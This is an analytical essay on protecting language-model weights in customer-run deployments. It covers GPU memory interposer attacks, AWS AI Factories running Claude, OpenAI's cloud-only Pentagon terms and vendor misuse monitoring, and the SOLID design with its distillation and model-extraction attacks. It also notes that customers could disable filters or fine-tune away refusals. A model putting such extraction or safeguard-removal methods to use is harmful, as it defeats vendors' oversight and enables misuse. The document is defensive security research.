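To reach the memory of a large data-centre GPU, a physical attacker would have to open the chip package, because the memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket between them for an interposer. NVIDIA's stated threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", a category in which Gu and colleagues include opening the package to probe its internal connections or memory. They consider this technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, though a customer with several GPUs and a large budget could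 afford to ruin a few. TEE.fail and DDRop avoid opening the package by obtaining the weights, or the key to them, before they reach the GPU.

Some NVIDIA products keep the memory outside the package. On one of them, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, the GPU encrypts its traffic with that memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, and part of the reason may be that the answer depends on the model of card.

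Nertney and Mandakolathur state that traffic over NVLink stays unencrypted in the protected mode for eight Hopper GPUs. This probably applies to the H200s in Google's connected servers.

Gu and colleagues also tested a single H100 for leaks that need no physical attack. They tried to read all 4,194,304 positions in the GPU's control area from the host. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still gave some value, and NVIDIA has not published what these values mean. Some information about the commands between CPU and GPU travelled unencrypted, and an attacker might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time a transfer took could also reveal its size. The researchers reported these flaws to NVIDIA. None of the flaws exposed weights, but the researchers could not fully assess NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, through which most AI programs use the GPU.

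### Countermeasures

A redesigned processor could provide freshness and vary its encryption, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them existing processors cannot gain these features through an update. The researchers expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Until processors are redesigned, vendors can try to make the attacks harder or detect them.

Checks at start-up can miss an interposer. Intel's firmware looks for one sign of tampering when the server starts, pairs of addresses that lead to the same memory, but Battering RAM evaded that kind of check by behaving normally until the server was running. A server could also refuse to start if its memory ran below the rated speed, which might catch the TEE.fail equipment but not DDRop. Repeating the tests during operation would help only if the interposer happened to drop the test's writes.

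Software can reduce the leak from repeated ciphertext by adding fresh random data to a secret each time it writes the secret to memory. Intel suggests this for secrets with few possible values, though it uses extra memory. A vendor could do this in its own key-handling code but not in Intel's attestation software, and it doesn't protect against dropped writes.

A stolen attestation key works on any computer, so a thief could buy a used server, extract its key at home and use it to pose as a customer's machine. Intel servers have platform certificates that identify them, so a broker can prevent this by accepting reports only from machines on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) offers a similar assurance for confidential virtual machines,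 and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines.

These measures depend on the listed site being trustworthy, so they are close to useless against a hostile customer. A hospital's server would be on the list and in the right building, and the broker would keep accepting its reports after the hospital had tampered with it. Approved lists do stop an outside attacker who has stolen the encrypted file and wants to open it elsewhere. They also force a disloyal employee to work on the real server, where colleagues might notice.

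Tamper-evident hardware is also meant to protect against a hostile customer. The vendor can seal the server's case so that opening it leaves a mark, or fit sensors that erase the keys when someone opens it, as some hardware security modules do. A seal reveals the theft only at the next inspection, and a TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Sensors could prevent the theft, but they would have to keep working when the customer unplugs the server.

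Sealing also complicates repairs, because a customer that cannot open its own server has to wait for someone the vendor trusts to replace a failed fan or memory module. Sealing would be hard to combine with Google's connected product, for which the customer buys and maintains the server, but easier with the air-gapped version, for which Google supplies the hardware. The protection would have to begin at the factory, because someone could plant an interposer while the server is in transit, as De Meulemeester and colleagues warn. A vendor that wants more protection than seals and sensors provide can post its own staff beside the machine.

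## Vendor-run systems inside the customer's building: Claude in AWS AI Factories

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres on equipment that AWS installs and operates. Amazon described it as the first time Claude had run on customers' premises. Under this arrangement, Anthropic relies on Amazon rather than on its own staff to guard the machines.

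### What each side supplies

The offer builds on AI Factories, which AWS (2025) had launched a year earlier to put its AI hardware in other organisations' data centres. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS provides the rest, including AI chips (its own Trainium or NVIDIA GPUs), networking, storage and databases. The customer's staff use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, as AWS's cloud customers do. The system serves one customer, or a group that the customer trusts, such as several agencies of one government.

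AWS estimates in its FAQ that installation takes three to six months once the building is ready. It gives a price only after assessing the site with the customer. That rules out a small hospital, which could more easily house the single eight-GPU server Google requires for Gemini.

Customers can choose among the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and in some countries Fable, Anthropic's strongest public line. DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* reports that new Claude models will reach the AI Factories as they become available in AWS Regions, the geographic groups of data centres in Amazon's cloud. Google offers its on-site customers the lighter Flash models, so Anthropic is exposing more valuable weights than Google. Fable may be restricted because of concern about theft in particular countries, though export rules or a chip shortage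 could also explain it.

Amazon named three interested organisations: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes legal software; and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) quotes their reasons. Gökhan Gökçay of Akbank said that local rules oblige Turkish banks to keep their systems and data in the country. Daniel Bichuetti of Forlex cited law firms' duty of confidentiality. Petrobras said it was still weighing the technical and economic case.

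*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Akbank was already using the system for customer support and risk management. Amazon made a weaker claim, listing all three among organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises", and Gökçay spoke of what the models could contribute. The announcement is therefore evidence of demand, but it is too early for evidence of how well the system works or how secure it is.

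### Zero operator access

Whoever administers an ordinary server can read its memory, so an outside operator could read data that a bank wanted to keep from outsiders. AWS addresses this with Nitro, the hardware and firmware that isolate customers' virtual machines on its servers. AWS states in its FAQ that its staff and systems have no mechanism for logging in to a Nitro host, reading the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or reading customer data on encrypted storage.

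Amazon says the newest generation, Nitro v7, extends what it calls Zero Operator Access to the chips that run the model, both Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs, and that Bedrock supports it while a model is answering. The model's developer cannot see the customer's text either. On its product page, AWS says that under this design "no one, including AWS" can access the customer's sensitive work.

This is a stronger promise than zero data retention, because it covers what AWS's staff can do as well as what they agree to do. But AWS designs, installs and operates Nitro, so the customer relies on one company at every step. In *Claude on-premises*, Cornelißen (2026) looked for an independent check of Zero Operator Access and found none. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for more oversight, since AWS offers to work with customers on monitoring and auditing access to their data.

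Matt Garman, the head of AWS, spoke mostly about speed when he presented Nitro v7. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes him as saying that its bandwidth is 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of the previous version. In the quotes, he discusses security only in general terms.

### What the companies publish about the weights

All of these promises protect the customer's data from AWS and Anthropic. The companies have published very little about protecting the weights from the customer. Amazon states that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but does not list the requirements beside that claim. According to Infobae, TechCrunch reported that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* points out that the customer does not download the model. Cornelißen found no statement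 about who owns the copy of the weights in the building, and nobody has suggested that the customer may take it away.

AWS's FAQ describes encryption of data at rest and in transit, but doesn't mention encryption of data in memory or protection against someone who opens a server. The FAQ predates the Claude offer, so Anthropic may have required more. The FAQ and the product page don't specify who holds the key to the weights, what happens to that key if a server goes missing, whether the server cases have tamper sensors, or which company bears the loss if the weights leak.

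Anthropic has reasons to withhold some of these details, since a published list of sensors would help a thief. Google has published more about its connected product, including the check that shuts the system down after 30 minutes without contact. Without similar details from Anthropic, outsiders have to judge the arrangement by who controls each part of it.

### The three thieves when AWS runs the machine

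Anthropic already trusts AWS with its weights. Claude runs in Amazon's cloud, and TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* mentions a group of AWS data centres built for training Claude models. An AI Factory therefore doesn't add another company that handles the weights, but it does put them in a building that AWS doesn't control.

This arrangement mostly improves protection against outside attackers. A hacker who takes over a bank's network normally gains its administrators' access, which on a self-run server includes the weight file. In an AI Factory, the bank's administrators can only send requests to Bedrock, so the hacker can misuse the model but has no route to the file. However, AWS becomes a more attractive target because it manages every AI Factory through a link to one of its Regions, and a flaw in that management system could expose many sites at once.

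The arrangement also removes most of the insiders on the customer's side. Mistral's model leaked because an employee of a customer had the file, which an Akbank employee would not have. AWS's technicians have physical access instead, and only AWS personnel may operate the machine. If Nitro works as described, they cannot log in to the hosts either, but a technician replacing memory modules would have a good opportunity to fit an interposer. Larry Carvalho, a consultant, told TechTarget at the 2025 launch that AWS would need "boots on the ground" to install and maintain hardware, and doubted whether it had the capacity of established rivals. Relying on contractors would give physical access to more people unknown to Anthropic.

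AWS lets customers set nationality or security-clearance requirements for local staff. These rules address a government's fear of foreign technicians, but they could work against Anthropic, because a state that chooses the machine's maintenance staff from its own cleared citizens also has influence over them.

A hostile customer loses about half of its advantages. Attacks such as Fabricked and Mior need control of the server's start-up firmware or hypervisor, which AWS keeps. AWS can also install a security fix without waiting for the customer to agree, whereas an isolated site may run old firmware for months. The customer also has no legitimate reason to open a server's case, unlike in Google's connected arrangement, where the customer buys and maintains the server.

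The customer still owns the doors, the cameras and the power supply. To fit an interposer overnight, it would have to switch a server off, and AWS would see the server disappear from its network, but the customer could blame a power cut. To guard against this, AWS would have to send someone to inspect the machine after every unexplained outage, or keep its own staff and locks on the room at all times. AWS promises the same security standards as in its own Regions and assesses each data centre beforehand, but in a Region it also employs or hires the guards.

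AWS also installs AI Factories in space that the customer rents from a co-location provider, a company that leases room in shared data centres. The provider's staff then have physical access too, and neither the vendor nor the operator chose them.

This arrangement puts AWS between the customer and the weights, whereas on-premises deployment normally has no such intermediary. A bank that wanted the weights would have to deceive AWS, which watches the machine constantly and has a large cloud business to lose if Claude leaks. That would probably deter a bank. A state that controls the site, the staff rules and the electricity could still try, starting with the hardware attacks described in the previous section.

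### What the customer gives up

Customers usually move a model on site to gain independence, but an AI Factory gives them rather little. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* describes Anthropic's diagram of the system, in which prompts, answers and stored data stay in the customer's data centre while management and software updates pass through an outside AWS Region. Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of running the system without a network connection. A classified network with no outside link would need a different system, such as the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud.

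The link can also lead developers to break data residency rules by accident. According to AWS's FAQ, training and inference stay inside the AI Factory unless the customer chooses to connect them to services in the Region. Databases such as DynamoDB run in the Region, so a programmer at a bank who builds a chat tool in the usual AWS way and saves the conversations in DynamoDB would send them out of the building. This would break the bank's residency rule even if the hardware worked correctly.

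Legally, the customer deals mainly with Amazon. *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, from Anthropic, states that AWS is the data processor when customers use Claude through Bedrock. A European company may therefore not have to notify its own clients of Anthropic as a further processor. The CLOUD Act remains a problem because AWS and Anthropic are both US companies. Cornelißen notes that neither announcement addresses how far the act applies to a system that AWS claims it cannot open. If the claim is true, AWS would have little to hand over, though a court could perhaps order it to change the software.

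Cornelißen usefully separates whether the vendor sees the customer's data from whether the customer could carry on if the vendor refused to continue or its government forbade it to. An AI Factory is much better than the cloud at keeping data from the vendor. But the customer could not carry on after such a refusal or ban, because AWS runs the servers in the customer's building and Anthropic decides which models they hold. A customer that needs to be sure it could carry on has to run an open-weight model.

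### OpenAI, the Pentagon and Los Alamos

A vendor that gives up control of the machine can lose control over how its model is used, as well as its weights. This concern was central to OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, days after a public standoff between the department and Anthropic. OpenAI's models would run on the department's classified network, but only in the cloud. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* lists three uses that OpenAI ruled out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

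OpenAI argued that the cloud made these limits enforceable. It would keep full control of its "safety stack" (the filters and other safeguards around the model) and could run and update classifiers to check that the department stayed within the limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the government. OpenAI would not supply a version without safeguards or put models on edge devices (computers in the field), where they could end up in lethal autonomous weapons.

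In this arrangement the concern is that the customer will misuse the model, not steal it. The Pentagon has no commercial use for a stolen copy of GPT, but it might want the model to do something OpenAI has forbidden. A customer that controls the machine can turn the filters off, and although this use would breach the contract, OpenAI might never find out.

The argument is good, but classifiers can recognise a request to select targets more easily than they can recognise surveillance, which may consist of thousands of dull requests to summarise records. OpenAI's engineers would also be examining secret work for a customer that can restrict what they see. Controlling the safeguards lets OpenAI notice some violations, but it does not prove that the limits hold.

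OpenAI had earlier accepted a more exposed arrangement. In January 2025 it announced that it and Microsoft would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. OpenAI planned to have researchers with security clearances review selected uses and advise on safety, instead of monitoring traffic from its own servers.

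Los Alamos is an unusually safe place to keep model weights. It already guards nuclear secrets, so its defences against hackers and disloyal employees are probably better than the vendor's. It also has few users, all of whom have had background checks. Under these conditions, a few cleared reviewers could plausibly replace automatic monitoring. Hardly any commercial customer could reproduce these conditions.

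OpenAI has since allowed its models into other customers' buildings too. AWS now offers them alongside Claude in AI Factories, and ENTER.CO reports that availability depends on geography. This fits the reasoning behind the Pentagon agreement, which insisted on the cloud to keep control over the software, because AWS controls the software in an AI Factory even though the building belongs to someone else. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI depends on Amazon, the operator, to keep the safeguards running.

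### How much the vendor can still see

In its own cloud, a vendor can study flagged conversations, compare the behaviour of different customers and improve its filters when it finds a new kind of attack. Some of this remains possible in an AI Factory. According to HeadTopics, automated safety checks in the customer's data centre still filter requests for help with cyberattacks. AWS can presumably keep those filters up to date, because it manages the software from outside.

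Anthropic's staff cannot review the text, since the company has no access to it. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automatic scanning of text that the customer stores, could partly replace human review. It already works with Claude on Bedrock, but the companies have not made clear whether it covers AI Factories. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing follows a similar idea.

The vendor also loses the ability to compare activity across customers. Help Net Security reports that in September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A vendor that serves all its customers from its own cloud can recognise the same method when it reappears in a different account, whereas a scanner confined to one building covers only the activity there.

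Counting requests would be a poor replacement. AWS could in principle report how much a customer uses Claude without revealing any text, which might expose an attempt at distillation. But the three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused needed about 16 million exchanges. A bank with 10,000 employees, each sending a modest number of requests on 250 working days, reaches the same total:

16,000,000 ÷ (10,000 × 250) = 6.4 requests per employee per day

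So a laboratory's campaign to copy the model and a bank's heavy use would look alike in the metering data. Distinguishing them would require examining the pattern of questions in the prompt text.

### Whether a vendor should accept the loss

The best reason to accept it is that on-site customers are few, known and easy to sue. Much of the abuse Anthropic has described came through fraudulent accounts or stolen credentials. An AI Factory takes months to install at a known location, so its owner would find it hard to hide. The owner would also be the first victim of a stolen password or an agent that breaks into internal databases, so it wants to catch them too.

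If Anthropic refused to install Claude at a bank that isn't allowed to send its data out, the bank would probably run an open-weight model with whatever filters it could set up itself. Monitoring inside an AI Factory is weaker than monitoring in the cloud, but it is still better than relying on those filters.

The case against is that on-site monitoring works worst when the customer is the one misusing Claude. Alerts go to the customer, which helps an employer catch a rogue employee, but if a security ministry were using Claude to track dissidents, the alerts would go to that same ministry. Anthropic could ask AWS to pass on the category of each alert, but a government customer may refuse to allow this for the same reason it refused the cloud. If it agreed, Anthropic would still have to decide whether to cut off a customer based on a category it could not verify.

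The tradeoff also depends on how capable the model is. Missing some fraud committed with Haiku is tolerable, but the same gap in monitoring would be more dangerous with a model as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic left off the list of models for AI Factories.

A sensible vendor would therefore sell on-site access readily to banks and law firms, keep its most dangerous models in its own cloud, and vet governments much more carefully than companies. The contract could also give the vendor some visibility, such as the right to receive alert categories and usage totals and to send a cleared reviewer when they look wrong. Los Alamos accepted such reviewers, and a bank that already lets financial regulators read its files might find the condition tolerable.

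## Hiding only a few layers: the SOLID proposal

An AI Factory protects Claude by putting Amazon in charge of the machine. SOLID (Semi-Open Local Infrastructure Deployment), a research design, needs no operator on site. The vendor keeps a few of the model's layers inside a TEE and gives the customer the rest in readable form, so the customer can fine-tune them on its own records with its own software. Huang and colleagues, from four Chinese universities, published the final version of the paper in November 2025. Their tests suggest that a thief who copies the readable 97.5% of a large model does not get a working model.

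### Which layers stay hidden

SOLID hides the bottom two of the 80 layers in Llama2-70B, the largest of the five models tested. A prompt enters the TEE and passes through these two layers, which turn it into one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. An ordinary GPU then runs the other 78 layers and produces the answer.

Two of the 80 layers make up 2.5% of the model, or about 3.5 GB at 2 bytes per weight. That would fit in the protected memory of a server processor, so the customer might not need GPUs with a confidential-computing mode. The paper's table gives the share as 2.5%, but its text gives 1.25%, which is the share for one layer. The January 2025 preprint contains the same error.

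Some earlier designs hid the top of the model instead. In 2020 Mo and colleagues proposed DarkneTZ, which protected part of a small neural network on devices such as phones. Huang and colleagues mainly compare SOLID with a version that hides only the last layer of an LLM, which they also call DarkneTZ.

Hiding the bottom layers also makes fine-tuning simpler. Training works backwards from the model's output, calculating how each layer's weights should change. If the hidden bottom layers stay fixed, this calculation can stop before it reaches the TEE, whereas with hidden top layers it would have to pass back through the TEE at every training step.

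### The attack and the distillation ratio

The thief in these experiments knows the architecture of the whole model and has the weights of every exposed layer. They can ask the model questions and read the vectors that leave the TEE. The attack has three steps:

1. The thief collects 51,000 questions and the model's answers. Half of the questions come from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and half from training material for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.
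2. They fill the gap left by the hidden layers with layers of the same shape and random weights.
3. They train the assembled model to give the recorded answers.

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the last step. The first retrains all the layers, and the second trains only the replacements. The third trains the replacements to produce the same vectors as the hidden layers, without using the final answers.

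They measure success by the distillation ratio:

distillation ratio = copy's score ÷ original's score

A low ratio is good for the vendor, but it doesn't fall to zero on a test where guessing earns points. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, Llama2-70B scored 80.69% and the copy made against SOLID scored 50.49%, a ratio of 62.6%. A copy that had learned nothing would score about 50% by guessing, a ratio of about 62%.

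On MMLU, which has four choices per question, the same copy scored 23%, about what guessing would give, against the original's 63%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer, it scored 0.01% against 53%. The ratio of the copy's score to the original's averaged 21.9% over all the tests. The copy was useless despite this average, nearly all of which came from eight tests with fixed choices, where guessing earns some points.

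| Model | Layers SOLID hides | Ratio under SOLID | Ratio with every layer hidden | Ratio with only the last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | 21.9% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 25.3% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 22.5% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) | 2 of 32 | 23.9% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

These figures come from the attack that retrains all the layers, and the Llama2-70B averages match those in the preprint. SOLID's apparent advantage over full protection on three of the models only reflects how well each copy happened to guess. The fifth model, Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion weights, showed the same pattern. On Llama2-70B, the average hardly varied across the three attacks, staying between 21.9% and 22.6% under SOLID and between 77% and 78% with only the last layer hidden.

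Hiding only the last layer is therefore poor protection. The copy of Llama2-70B kept more than 98% of the original's score on tests of common sense and about 80% on mathematics. It did worse at recalling facts, keeping 40% of the original's score on one set of search-engine questions. The copy of Llama2-7B reached 110% of the original's score on MMLU, probably because half of the attack's questions came from MMLU's training material.

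The gap widened when the researchers increased the number of attack examples against Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000. The average ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% under SOLID.

### Why the bottom layers matter more

To find out whether position matters, Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time and repeated the attack. Hiding any of the first eight layers left the copy guessing. Further up, protection weakened steadily. In the following figures the researchers divided average scores, so a copy that only guesses gets about 31%:

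| Hidden layer (counting from 0) | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 16 | 37% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 24 | 69% |
| 30 | 86% |

The SOLID proposal calls the point where protection starts to fail the "transition layer". It came at about layer 14 in Llama2-7B and layer 24 in Mistral-7B. In Phi-2, hiding the first two layers gave a ratio of 29%, but hiding the next two gave 56%, so a vendor can't assume that hiding just any low layer will work.

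The paper offers a theorem to explain the transition, using a simplified model. Let X be a table with one row for each token. Each layer computes

X + SX

where S is a table of positive attention weights, and each of its rows adds up to 1. In other words, the layer adds to every token a weighted average of all the tokens.

The proof separates what the tokens have in common from what distinguishes them. Averaging identical rows gives the same row back, so each layer doubles the common part. The differences grow more slowly, by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1 and depends on how large the weights can be. After enough layers, the common part is so much larger than the differences that every token's vector points in the same direction. The matrix of these vectors then has rank one, and the model can no longer distinguish one token from another.

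Now suppose the thief has replaced a layer at a fraction α of the way up a model with L layers. The layers above it double the common part about (1 − α)L times, while the differences can have grown by at most (1 + β) to the power L. The common part is certain to win if

α < 1 − log₂(1 + β)

With β = 0.5, the limit is about 0.415, or layer 33 of 80. The copy's output collapses if the thief's replacement is below that point. Above it, collapse is not guaranteed, because whatever replacement the thief uses, the output does not collapse for at least one particular model and input.

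The theorem assumes that the model is infinitely deep, that only one layer is hidden, and that the thief leaves the exposed layers unchanged. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which hold most of the weights in a real layer. Researchers often accept such simplifications. A more serious problem is that the common part doubles in every layer of the genuine model too, so the original's output would also collapse for almost any input. The proof therefore cannot explain why only the copy fails.

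The experiments are much better evidence. A simpler explanation may be that each layer learns to work with the exact vectors the layer below produces. An error at the bottom then passes through dozens of layers that were not trained on inputs like it, whereas a thief who lacks only the last layer already has an almost finished answer.

### Choosing the number of layers without training

A vendor would need a lot of compute to find the right number of hidden layers by repeatedly attacking its own 70-billion-weight model, so SOLID uses a measure that needs less, called distillation difficulty. The vendor replaces the hidden layers with layers of random weights and, without any training, measures how badly the model predicts text. Huang and colleagues averaged this error over about 1,500 examples and three sets of random weights.

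The vendor starts by hiding only the bottom layer and adds one layer at a time. It stops when replacing the hidden layers with random ones produces at least 95% of the error of a completely random model. For Llama2-7B, one random bottom layer gave an error of 11.11, and a completely random model gave 11.19, so hiding one layer was enough. Both errors are higher than the roughly 10.4 that would come from giving each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability. With a random layer near the top instead, the error was only 3.06.

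The measure predicted the attacks' results well for the four models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. It failed on OPT-350M, which has 350 million weights. There the thief's copies kept more than 80% of the original's performance wherever the researchers placed the hidden layers, and the best place was the middle. The published figures for Phi-2 also don't fit the rule. Two random layers gave an error of 10.07, which is 89% of the 11.32 for the whole model, yet the researchers hid two layers.

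The justification for skipping the training is that a thief's training barely changes the weights of a large model. Huang and colleagues cite results for simple networks in which the change grows with the number of examples divided by the square root of the number of weights. For Llama2-70B and 51,000 examples, that is

51,000 ÷ √70,000,000,000 ≈ 0.2

With 16 million examples the measure would be about 60, and the approximation would be hard to defend. The measure is only a rough guide, since it was about 6 in the test with 500,000 examples on Llama2-7B and SOLID still resisted the attack. But the vendor would be relying on that experiment, because the reasoning behind the measure covers only small attacks.

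### What the customer can fine-tune

The customer's benefit from SOLID is the freedom to adapt the model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-70B for several kinds of work, and the results with two layers hidden were close to those with none hidden:

| Task | "Fully secured" model | SOLID | All layers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.2 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Programming | 24.9 | 44.0 | 44.6 |
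| Medicine | 53.7 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Law | 79.6 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| Finance | 55.6 | 87.5 | 88.2 |

The comparison with the "fully secured" model is misleading. That model's mathematics score, 53.15 before rounding, is exactly the score of Llama2-70B before any fine-tuning, and the mathematics scores for the other four models follow the same pattern. The researchers seem to have assumed that nobody can fine-tune a model whose layers are all hidden, so they compared tuned models with an untuned one.

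That assumption is too strong, because an approved training program can fine-tune a sealed model inside the TEE. A model tuned this way would probably come close to the right-hand column of the table. SOLID adds the freedom to use a training program the vendor has not approved.

This advantage shrinks quickly if the vendor hides more layers. After fine-tuning, Llama2-7B scored 29.3 on mathematics with no layers hidden and 29.0 with the bottom layer hidden. With the bottom five layers hidden it scored 21.8, barely better than its 20.2 without fine-tuning. A vendor that hid a few more layers in response to a stronger attack could therefore lose most of the reason for using SOLID.

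One reason Huang and colleagues give for not releasing weights is that malicious users could get around safety mechanisms. But a customer who can retrain 78 of 80 layers can probably train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests without stealing the other two. If the vendor found out, it could limit the damage by refusing to restart the TEE on that customer's machine.

### A thief with a better starting point

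The attacks on SOLID start from random weights, but a real thief could often start from a public model's weights. Many vendors fine-tune a public model on private data, which usually changes the weights only slightly. The thief could replace the hidden bottom layers with the public model's and might have a working copy before querying the vendor's model at all.

Mistral's leaked model would have been open to this, because it came from Llama 2 and had the same 80 layers as the model in these experiments. If Mistral had hidden the bottom two layers, the hobbyists who downloaded the rest could have tried substituting Meta's public layers within hours. Whether the swap would have worked depends on how much Mistral's training changed those layers.

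Huang and colleagues did not test this attack, although they cite TEESlice, a 2024 design for protecting models "when attackers have pre-trained models". The test would have been easy because their Llama 2 models were the chat versions, which Meta had fine-tuned from public base models. They could have replaced the hidden layers with the base models' layers. Distillation difficulty wouldn't reveal this risk, because it measures how badly random layers perform. A vendor that starts from a public model shouldn't use SOLID without running this test.

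A vendor that trains its model from scratch has better protection. Two models trained separately arrange their internal numbers differently, so one model's bottom layers would feed the other nonsense. The thief would have to learn the missing layers from data, and SOLID supplies plenty of it. Each token that leaves the TEE is a vector of 8,192 numbers in Llama2-70B, and the two hidden layers contain about 1.75 billion weights. The number of observations therefore matches the number of unknown weights after

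1,750,000,000 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 214,000 tokens

or about 430 prompts of 500 tokens each. This doesn't mean the thief could solve for the weights, since the layers are not simple equations and the attack that imitated the vectors failed. It does mean that the obstacle is the difficulty of the training, which a skilled laboratory might overcome, and not a shortage of information.

The attacks were fairly basic in other ways too. The thief asked general questions, though single words or other carefully chosen prompts might reveal more about the hidden layers. For Llama2-70B, the researchers trained on 51,000 examples for three passes, from one set of random starting weights. A rival laboratory could also keep the exposed layers fixed and train the missing ones on billions of words of ordinary text, without querying the model. SOLID withstood the attacks its designers tried, but there is no proof that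 a better one would fail.

*CoreGuard* (Li et al., 2025) warns that attackers who can't extract all of a model's weights can still exploit it by fine-tuning it. Some designs try to prevent this by disguising the exposed layers, but *Game of Arrows* (2025) describes a weakness common to the lightweight disguises then in use.

SOLID also depends on the TEE as much as full protection does. The attacks with interposers and forged attestation reports would work against it, and the thief would need to obtain only 3.5 GB to complete the model.

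### Whether full protection is too slow

Huang and colleagues justify exposing most of the model by arguing that running all of a large model in a TEE is prohibitively slow. This was a reasonable worry when TEEs were mainly small protected areas in ordinary processors. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes confidential virtual machines with GPU support as a way to improve efficiency, and on recent NVIDIA servers, protecting the whole model usually slows it by a few per cent.

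The SOLID paper does not measure how fast SOLID itself runs. If the two hidden layers ran on a CPU, every token would go through that slower processor before reaching the GPU, so SOLID could be slower than a fully protected model on a Blackwell server. SOLID makes most sense for customers that own older GPUs without a confidential mode or insist on using their own training software. For other customers, the case for exposing 97.5% of the weights is now weak.

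### Distillation limits every kind of protection

A thief can distil even a perfectly sealed model from its answers. In the experiments, the ratio for a fully hidden Llama2-70B was 22.8%, but a real thief would probably do better. The thief in that test tried to train a 70-billion-weight model from random initial weights with 51,000 examples. A competent thief would start from a good open-weight model.

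Suppose the closed model scores 80 on some test and the best open-weight model scores 72. The thief has a ratio of 72 ÷ 80 = 90% without stealing anything. If training on the closed model's answers raises the score to 76, the thief has closed half of the gap, but the ratio is 95%, which suggests an almost complete theft. For a sealed model, the share of the gap closed is the more useful measure because it excludes what the thief could have downloaded legally.

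Attackers have also used far more exchanges than these experiments did. Anthropic counted 16 million in total across the campaigns against Claude, over 300 times the experiments' usual 51,000 and 32 times their largest test. The laboratories it accused already had capable models, so they presumably used Claude's answers to improve those models rather than train new ones from scratch. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they gained.

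On a customer's own server, a thief would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the server produces 1,000 tokens per second and each answer has 500 tokens, 500,000 answers take

500,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 250,000 seconds

or just under three days. Sixteen million would take about three months. A bank could leave the machine running at night and generate a laboratory-sized collection within a year, at little cost beyond electricity.

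Under SOLID, the top layers run on the customer's GPU, so the customer can read the probability that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary. For Llama 2 that is 32,000 numbers per step. A vendor that seals the whole model can return only the finished text, which reveals one chosen token per step. Developers prefer to use the full probabilities when they distil their own models, and a customer could use them to train a different model. The SOLID experiments tested only whether a thief could rebuild the same model.

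A query limit in the TEE would slow a thief as much under SOLID as under full protection, because every prompt must pass through the hidden layers. If the whole model is sealed, the vendor can watermark the text it generates, and a model trained on that text may show traces of the copying. But under SOLID, the customer controls the layers that choose the words and can leave the watermark out.

Answers can also reveal information about the vendor's training data. Huang and colleagues tested an attack that tries to tell whether a particular text was in Llama2-7B's training data. With SOLID in place, the attack scored 72, where guessing scores 50, and their best available defence reduced that to 58. If a vendor fine-tunes a model on one hospital's records and sells it to another, hiding layers won't prevent this kind of leak.

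## Disguising weights on an untrusted GPU: ArrowCloak and the attacks on it

SOLID leaves most of a model readable and relies on a thief being unable to replace the hidden layers. Another family of designs mathematically disguises every weight before sending it to the customer's ordinary GPU, and a small program inside a TEE corrects the GPU's results. ArrowCloak, published in 2025, came from researchers who had just found a way to break earlier disguises. By September 2026, two other groups had broken ArrowCloak.

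### Why the work has to leave the TEE

These designs are for machines whose GPUs have no confidential mode, where an administrator can read the weights. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used only administrator rights to recover every byte of three small models on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small board whose processor and GPU share one memory.

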